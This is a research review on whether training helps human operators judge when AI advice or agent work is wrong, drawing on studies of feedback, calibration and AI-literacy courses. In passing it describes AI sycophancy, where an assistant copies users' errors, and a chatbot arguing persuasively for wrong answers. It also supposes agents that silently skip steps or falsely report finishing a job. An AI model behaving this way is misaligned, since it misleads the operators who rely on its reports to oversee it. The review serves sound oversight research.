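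Few of these studies checked whether trainees had simply become harder to convince, but Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) did in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. They compared 113 American undergraduates in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The teacher first got students to commit to a simple rule in an easy case, for instance that eating chocolate one day and getting acne the next doesn't show that chocolate causes acne. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases mixed in with problems about other rules, and when they broke the rule the teacher reminded them of the easy case. This method assumes that people already apply the right rule sometimes and need practice in recognising when it applies, whereas Korteling and colleagues attribute biases to the brain's wiring.

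Students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). By the end of the semester, students in the class had improved on four of the five rules it taught, with effects between 0.91 and 2.01. They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which few had committed at the start. Two other questions contained arguments that students should accept. The table shows the average ratings of the 28 trained and 66 untrained students who also took a test with new questions 16 months later.

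| Argument | Group | Before | End of semester | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound, about a cause | Trained | 4.54 | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| | Untrained | 4.32 | 4.26 | 4.98 |
| Sound, about a cause | Trained | 4.14 | 3.79 | 3.68 |
| | Untrained | 4.11 | 3.86 | 4.17 |
| Unsound, about a course of action | Trained | 5.50 | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| | Untrained | 5.29 | 5.45 | 4.95 |
| Sound, about a course of action | Trained | 5.89 | 6.57 | 5.57 |
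| | Untrained | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.27 |

Before the class, students found the unsound causal argument slightly more convincing than the sound one. At the end of the semester, trained students rated the sound argument 1.47 points above the unsound one, mainly because they had lowered their rating of the unsound one. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings. Sixteen months later the difference had shrunk to 0.29 points, though untrained students still preferred the unsound argument. The lesson about courses of action lasted better. Trained students rated the sound argument 3.25 points above the unsound one, compared with 1.32 points for untrained students. But trained students were also somewhat more sceptical of the sound argument, rating it 5.57 against the untrained group's 6.27.

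Students chose their own classes, each rule had only one question per test, and the course teacher was one of the researchers who set the questions. Only 28 trained students were left at the end, so the long-term figures are rough. The class took a whole semester. Bishop and colleagues call it expensive, and think its extended practice and feedback were probably important to the result.

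## The case for training: practice with feedback on an AI's answers

Most of the courses described so far taught general principles and then checked whether people applied them. In graded practice, operators judge an AI's answers one at a time and learn after each judgment whether the answer was right. Supporters think operators need this practice more than they need explanations of how the AI works. An explanation can sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong, and operators who never learn the right answers have little chance to notice.

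### Explanations with and without feedback

The broadest evidence comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), in which Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies of people making decisions with an AI's help. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had already pooled the same studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger's team suspected that most of the studies had given people no chance to learn. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 tasks, and participants never saw the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that were shown the right answers.

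The re-analysis measures *synergy*, the performance of the person and the AI together minus that of the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. Where the AI explained its advice, synergy was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. The second figure comes from only 24 results, and its 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. The evidence that the two figures differ is stronger, with a 97% probability that synergy was higher with feedback. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results support combining explanations with practice, but they don't show that practice can replace explanations.

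None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or go without, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) varied feedback in its experiments and measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the AI's prediction. Feedback increased this movement more, and more reliably, than information about how the AI reached its predictions, though greater reliance on an AI does not necessarily mean better judgment.

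### Fifty trials with four kinds of AI confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn when to believe an AI. They recruited 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether that judgment was correct. Each correct judgment earned one cent.

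There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so looking harder was no use. Participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its being right, and only the feedback could teach them that. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four AIs:

- The standard AI was usually more than 50% confident when right and less than 50% confident when wrong.
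- The overconfident AI gave higher numbers throughout, so the best policy was to believe it only above 75%.
- The underconfident AI gave lower numbers, and the best cut-off was 25%.
- The reversed AI was usually more confident when wrong than when right.

Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the trials correctly. The table shows the share that participants judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
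|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

All four AIs were right half the time, so believing every answer or none would have scored about 50%. People could do better by requiring more confidence from the overconfident AI before believing it, and less from the underconfident one. With the standard AI, whose best cut-off was 50% confidence, the share of right answers that people accepted rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.63 to 2.20, while their overall tendency to accept answers (the criterion) hardly changed, from −0.27 to −0.18. An operator course should aim for this pattern of better discrimination with little change in the criterion. Discrimination also rose with the other three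 AIs, and expected calibration error fell in all four groups.

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. At first people accepted 68% of its wrong answers and only 51% of its right ones, for a d′ of about −0.44. By the end they accepted 35% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.00. But 44% of participants in this group never learned the pattern, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Fewer than 15% failed by the same standard with each of the other AIs.

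### How one mistake changes a person's trust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short equation. It uses the *logit* of a probability p, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit is 0 when p is 50%, about 2.20 when p is 90%, and about −2.20 when p is 10%. If c is the confidence the AI states, and v is the person's belief that the AI is right, then:

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

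The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every level of stated confidence. The number w is sensitivity to confidence, meaning how much more the person believes a confident answer than an unsure one. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. Someone with a negative w believes the AI less when it is more confident, which is the right response to the reversed AI.

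After each trial the person learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The difference between this outcome and the person's belief is the prediction error, δ = g − v. Both numbers then change in proportion to the error:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × logit(c)

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how strongly the person reacts. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning.

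Suppose a new operator starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the average starting values that Li and Steyvers estimated. Suppose also that both learning rates are 0.18, which is only a convenient middle value on which they centred their assumptions before fitting the data. The AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence.

1. Before the feedback, logit(v) = 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so the operator thinks the answer has an 89% chance of being right.
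2. The answer is wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.337.
5. For the next answer with 90% confidence, logit(v) = 0.44 + 0.337 × 2.20 = 1.18, which is a belief of about 76%.

The same mistake makes the operator doubt unsure answers less. The operator's belief in an answer the AI gives with 10% confidence rises from 29% to 43%, because the operator now thinks the AI's confidence is a weaker sign of whether it is right. A mistake at 50% confidence, where the logit is zero, would have changed only b, so people learn more from confident mistakes than from unsure ones.

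Over 50 trials, such updates lowered trust in the overconfident AI and raised it in the underconfident one, so practice evidently didn't just make people warier. Because the logit of 50% is zero, b alone determines what people believe about an answer with 50% confidence. With the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which lowered belief in such an answer from 65% to 13%. With the underconfident AI, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5, which raised belief from 64% to 92%. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to almost 3 with both of these AIs and with the standard one, as people discovered how informative the confidence was.

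People also learned more from the more surprising outcome. With the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones.

With the reversed AI, successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, and non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners had apparently stopped treating confidence as a good sign without starting to treat it as a bad one. According to the model, learners changed their sensitivity over 30 times as fast as non-learners after a wrong answer. The researchers estimated these rates from the same choices they used to form the two groups, so the rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it. The model's predictions matched 75% of individual choices.

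### What happened when feedback stopped

Operators usually train for a while, then work without feedback on their decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI's accuracy was 70% for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

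In the first experiment, 126 people did ten introductory tasks and then 30 more, all without feedback. After the introductory tasks, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI realised it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI realised it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Even so, people adopted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI than from the well-calibrated one, and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

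In the second experiment, another 126 people received training during the ten introductory tasks. They read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, saw whether each answer was right, and learned the AI's overall accuracy at the end. They got no feedback on the remaining 30 tasks. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one. The table compares the two experiments for people with the overconfident AI. Misuse is the rate of adopting wrong advice, and disuse is the rate of rejecting right advice.

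| Overconfident AI | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Misuse fell and disuse rose, and the change in accuracy was not significant. Participants seem to have become less willing to accept the AI's advice without getting much better at telling good advice from bad. With the underconfident AI, only recognition changed significantly among the four figures. Trained participants knew that its confidence was too low, but they still rejected about as much of its good advice as untrained participants did and rated its predictions as less trustworthy. Li and colleagues suggest that people treated poor self-assessment as a general defect, as they might in a coworker. Their preferred remedy was better-calibrated confidence scores,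 which would change the system instead of the operator.

The second line of research gave people much less to learn from than the first, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. An AI that claims 80% confidence on average but is right 70% of the time gets about seven answers right out of ten, instead of the expected eight. A perfectly calibrated AI that claimed 80% would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets, so ten answers were too few to diagnose overconfidence reliably. Most participants in the second experiment probably recognised it because the statement told them. The experiment therefore tested the statement and a little practice together, and its result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer practice. The result also comes from comparing people across two separate experiments, not within one randomised trial.

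Chatbots bring another difficulty because they can argue for their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had university students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In their third experiment, the researchers randomly chose which students would see the right answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, they picked one that the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the model argued against the student's answer.

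| Students who adopted the AI's wrong answer to the fifth question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students' readiness to accept the AI's answers also did not change systematically over the first four conversations, so they learned nothing useful from repeated exposure. With feedback, students quickly learned whether the AI had been reliable. But the AI's last answer was always wrong, and students who had watched it succeed were the most likely to accept that answer. Feedback had taught them how reliable the AI was overall, but not how to recognise a particular bad answer. An operator whose agent has worked well for months could easily make the same mistake.

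The students' own knowledge also mattered. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the last question was one the student was unsure about. The AI persuaded 61% of students, even after feedback had shown that it had given four wrong answers in a row. Graded practice may therefore help most in work that operators understand well enough to check themselves.

### Practising on failures

Engineers faced a similar problem with automated aids that rarely fail. Operators who have never seen a failure tend to stop checking, so some trainers introduce failures during practice. Psychologists in Berlin tested this method on engineering students with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

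*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. The researchers told all 24 students that a diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check the system. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another alarm three faults later, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from one failure in use as the second had from the training.

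However, students who had learned that the aid could miss faults watched more closely when it was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74% of all students accepted the diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues had the opposite result. Students trained on wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues concluded that trainers should include each kind of failure. For an AI agent, that might mean some runs in which it skips a step without saying so and others in which it reports something false. The 2008 experiment did not count correct diagnoses that students rejected, so we can't tell whether the training also caused unnecessary rejections.

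A larger experiment suggests that the benefit can last for at least a couple of hours. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 students use the same kind of simulation. Half met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then had 5 or 20 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one. Of the students who had not seen an earlier failure, 20.4% accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. In the longer sessions, trust recovered slowly as the aid kept working, but the students who had seen the early failure kept checking. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.

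Students sometimes made mistakes even after checking fully. Eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, an error that Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A company that measures diligence by whether an operator opened the agent's log would miss this error.

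These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman. According to the review, practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 4.5% of the experienced students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. But the fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is large enough to be useful. The samples are small (the percentages represent nine students and two), and all the participants were students working in a laboratory for a few hours.

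### Reviews and introductions to an AI teammate

Operators can also learn from a run after it ends. In an *after-action review*, a practice best known from the armed forces, people go over a mission on their own and then as a group, often with video and recordings of what team members said. They look for mistakes and usually classify each as an error of perception, decision-making or execution. Medical schools use similar debriefings after simulations.

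These categories suit agent logs. Suppose an agent merges the records of two customers who share a name. It may have failed to load the address column (perception), loaded the addresses but treated the shared name as enough to identify a match (decision-making), or correctly identified a different pair and then merged the wrong rows (execution). Each explanation leads to a different prediction about the next file, so a review could correct an operator who credits the agent with too much understanding or too little.

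*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for after-action reviews and a place to test agents. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The person can then replay the game from either player's point of view and ask GPT-4 what the agent did and why. GPT-4 bases its answers on a log of the agent's observations and actions and on notes about how the agent works. The paper gives no evidence that people who use the tool become better judges, and plausible but wrong answers could even mislead them. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier system that explained a robot's logs in clear language but was not consistently accurate, so reviewers would be wise to check such explanations against the recording.

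Other methods introduce operators to an agent before they work with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them in a surveillance game. Sixty people each flew an aircraft alongside one flown by an AI agent, and tried to identify targets and weapons without being shot down. One group read a six-page description of the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another flew a practice round with the agent. A control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in new situations.

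The groups' average scores in the game were nearly the same: 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the controls. In the quiz, the readers averaged 1.85 right answers, the practice group 1.84 and the controls 1.50, but the differences weren't significant. The quiz is close to the test of attributed understanding used here, since participants had to make predictions about new cases. But they took it after four rounds of play, so even the control group had had plenty of time to learn. Nobody graded participants' predictions during the practice.

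The introductions did change how people worked. Readers took direct control of the agent more often and left the dangerous task of identifying weapons to it, which was sensible because its aircraft was tougher. Many then stuck to this cautious plan and missed the highest scores. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run on its own, but understood less about why it acted as it did. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free experimentation. Their results are also a reason not to assume that technical staff need less training. Among people who had an introduction, those with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz and those without averaged 2.11, perhaps because the experienced group expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew.

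### From dot tasks to agent work

The dot task is a best case for graded practice. Half the participants finished it in about nine minutes or less, and they got immediate, unambiguous feedback on every judgment. Li and Steyvers did not test people later or on another task, so we don't know whether the skill lasts or transfers. Participants also had only one number to judge by, whereas an operator can read the agent's work and check parts of it. That could make learning easier, but it gives a fluent agent more opportunities to mislead.

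More accurate agents give operators less practice at catching errors. The dot-task AI was wrong half the time, so 50 trials contained about 25 mistakes to learn from. An agent that is right 95% of the time would make two or three mistakes in 50 runs, and about one operator in 13 would see none.

Feedback on real work is also worse. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of advice often arrive late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never arrive. A customer whose record an agent wrongly deleted may complain six months later, or may leave without complaining. The feedback is lopsided too, because faults in accepted work tend to come to light eventually, while rejected work is usually thrown away and nobody finds out that it was sound. An operator who is too strict could therefore stay too strict for years.

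A firm could avoid some of these problems by using old runs as practice cases. Once auditors had established which of last year's clean-ups were sound, trainees could read each log, estimate the chance that the work was sound, and then immediately learn whether it was. None of these experiments tested such a course, and 50 cases would take nearly 17 hours if each log took 20 minutes. The firm would also have to choose how many failures to include. A realistic mix might contain too few to learn from, but a set in which half the runs fail could teach trainees to expect failure half the time. Telling them the agent's real success rate might not correct this, since participants in the city-photograph experiment learned the AI's accuracy at the end of their training and still came to distrust its predictions.

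## The case against: instruction can raise suspicion without improving judgment

Graded practice takes much longer to prepare than an explanation of how an AI system works and where it tends to fail, or a simple warning to be careful. Such lessons aim to improve *AI literacy*, a person's knowledge of AI systems and ability to use them effectively and responsibly. The case against them is that they mostly make people suspicious. In signal detection theory, this means the criterion becomes stricter while discrimination (d′) stays the same or falls.

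### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

The result that fits this view best comes from a very small experiment, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). The experiment randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read a full or a shortened text. The short version described ChatGPT and its strengths. The full version also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips on using it wisely. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

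The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. The researchers had chosen four puzzles that ChatGPT solved correctly and four where its answer looked trustworthy but was wrong. For each puzzle, students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

The table shows the results, with d′ and the criterion (c) calculated from the group averages by the formulas given earlier.

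| | Full text (19 students) | Short text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 57% | 63% |

Students who had read about ChatGPT's weaknesses were less willing to accept its answers, and they seem to have been worse at telling which ones to accept. Most of the extra answers they rejected were right. If ChatGPT had been right nine times out of ten and students had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those who had read about its weaknesses would have made about 38 wrong decisions per hundred, compared with 23 for the others.

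The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Of the two differences in reliance, only the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025). The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text could have reduced over-reliance a lot or increased it somewhat. If we treat all 288 decisions as independent, the interval for the change in d′ (−0.96 to +0.25) includes zero, while the interval for the change in the criterion (+0.06 to +0.66) does not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the text made students stricter than that it damaged their judgment. These intervals are probably too narrow, because one student's eight decisions are not independent.

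Over-reliance fell by 7 points, which weakens Puppart and Aru's reason for doubting that students had developed a general aversion to ChatGPT. They argue that an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. If the criterion had moved by the same amount and d′ had stayed at 0.73, students would have accepted about 42% of the wrong answers and rejected about 30% of the right ones. A sample of 36 students is too small to distinguish that pattern from the one in the table.

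The time students took is another reason to consider their criteria for accepting answers. Students who spent longer deciding about wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru connect with slow, analytical thinking. But students who spent longer deciding about right answers also rejected more of them, so the extra time may have been associated more with doubt than with insight.

Many of the students probably couldn't solve the puzzles. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reading about chatbots doesn't teach someone the mathematics needed to find an error in a solution.

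### Telling people to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an even shorter intervention, an instruction to be careful, in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later in the laboratory versions, with advice from what they believed was an AI. Some sorted coloured shapes by a rule they had to work out, and others sorted real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

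Before the AI gave any advice, the researchers told all participants that it was good at the task but could make errors. They encouraged half the participants to simply use its classifications. They told the other half that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction made almost no difference to what people accepted.

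| | Told to stay sceptical | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| d′ for accepting advice | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| c | −0.45 | −0.49 |

Peters and Scharlau used a more sensitive measure. They calculated a d′ for the sorting task itself, which is how well each person told the two categories of image apart, with and without advice. Wrong advice reduced d′ about equally in both groups. Right advice raised it by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, a small but credible difference. The instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and gave no clear protection against bad advice. Only one of the four experiments, a laboratory experiment with shapes, showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

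These results don't support the hope that a line in the manual will sharpen operators' judgment, but they also show that a warning doesn't necessarily make people much warier. Participants read the instruction once and then judged 216 images, so they may have stopped thinking about it. Peters and Scharlau mention an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, and another by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change users' attitudes.

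Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice an AI's plausible but false answers and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures examined. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

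Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, which helps explain how instruction can raise suspicion without improving judgment. An operator may suspect that an answer is wrong but not check it, or check it and miss the error. A warning mainly affects scepticism. An operator who reads that an agent makes mistakes still has to find out which of the forty customer records it deleted today were deleted by mistake. Researchers have seldom measured the three steps separately, so when a warning fails we usually can't tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but checked badly.

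Teachers of media literacy have a similar problem. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023), a survey experiment on media literacy messages, started from the concern that warnings about misinformation may also make people suspicious of accurate information.

### Twenty hours of training for physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a trial later published in *NEJM AI*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, far more than four minutes of reading. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required participants to have hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

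The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

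Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

The trial can't show whether AI-literacy training works, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows only that bad advice still harmed physicians' performance after 20 hours of training.

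It may not even show that physicians believed the bad advice. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored the recommendation would still have had less help with that case than a colleague who received good advice. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that benefit on three of six cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, which is the whole effect in the later trial. The participants and average scores differed between the trials, so the match may be a coincidence. Measuring how much harm came from being misled would require a third group that received no AI advice on the flawed cases.

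The trained physicians in the earlier trial also appear to have under-relied on the language model, which scored 11.5 points higher alone than they did with its help. Again, every participant had received training, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have used more of its good advice.

A later experiment suggests that other measures can prevent errors that remain after training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations that contained planted errors in half the cases. Those who also saw information about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

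Medical students showed a related weakness after a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped. On balance, students still gained from using it, especially those whose first answers were weakest. This study had no group without the lecture either.

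### A two-hour workshop on prompts and answers

The best contrary evidence comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, but much of it was practical. In small groups, pupils received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They then ran the prompt, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if needed.

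Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three prompts contained the necessary details and three left out something important, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
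| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils rejected many more of the poor prompts and only a few more of the good ones. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it, and c is −0.35 with it and −0.62 without it. If these figures are right, the trained pupils were both more discriminating and stricter. They also judged the chatbot's answers better, in that their opinion of whether an answer was correct depended more closely on whether the prompt was good enough to produce a correct one.

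The improvement in discrimination is uncertain. Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference between the workshop's effects on good and poor prompts (p = .228). When they calculated d′ for each pupil separately, it averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference was not significant either (p = .150). The acceptance rates alone could therefore reflect pupils simply becoming stricter. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random. They excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who didn't finish it.

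Even if the trained pupils had only become stricter, they handled their rejections better. Pupils without the workshop tended to write worse answers when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, but trained pupils showed no such drop. Rejecting good work does less harm if the person can produce something equally good. If an operator sends back a sound clean-up of customer records and receives another sound one, they have lost some time, but redoing it badly by hand damages the file.

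Judging a prompt is also a different skill from judging an answer. The pupils decided whether an instruction was clear enough before the chatbot had produced anything. That skill matters to operators, who write instructions, but someone who learned it might still believe an agent that falsely reports finishing a job.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which training people to write prompts improved the AI's output. Before and after the training, sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with an AI assistant, and made a final decision. When people started with poor rankings, the assistant gave poorer advice, apparently because it picked up their reasoning instead of correcting it. This tendency to go along with the user is called *sycophancy*. After training, the assistant copied fewer of people's mistakes,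 though some errors still spread. In such a case, operators' opinions of an agent would be more accurate partly because the agent had become easier to judge, even if their skill at judging had not changed.

### Why the results differ

Puppart and Aru acknowledge that two earlier experiments with short texts also had encouraging results. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, gave people a brief text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it was trained on, and over-reliance fell significantly. Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute text on AI literacy and reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which a general shift toward trusting or distrusting the AI could not do alone.

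| Study | Instruction | Practice and feedback | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute general text | None | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | More right answers rejected |
| Peters and Scharlau | Advice to stay sceptical | None in judging the AI | Acceptance of advice and sorting accuracy | Slightly less benefit from right advice |
| Chiang and Yin | Short text about unfamiliar data | None in the text | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
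| Morrill and Noetel | 5-minute text on AI literacy | None in the text | Over- and under-reliance | Less of both |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop | Predicting, running and revising prompts | Choice of prompts, judgments of answers, follow-up questions | Fewer poor prompts accepted |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course | Hands-on prompting and evaluation | Diagnostic score with and without planted errors | Effect of training unknown |

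The length of the instruction does not explain the conflict, since a five-minute text worked and a four-minute text did not, and the longest course had no comparison group. Chance may also explain part of the conflict. The Estonian experiment was too small to rule out a reduction in over-reliance like the one the earlier researchers found, so it doesn't really contradict them on that point. It does conflict with Morrill and Noetel on under-reliance, which rose in one study and fell in the other.

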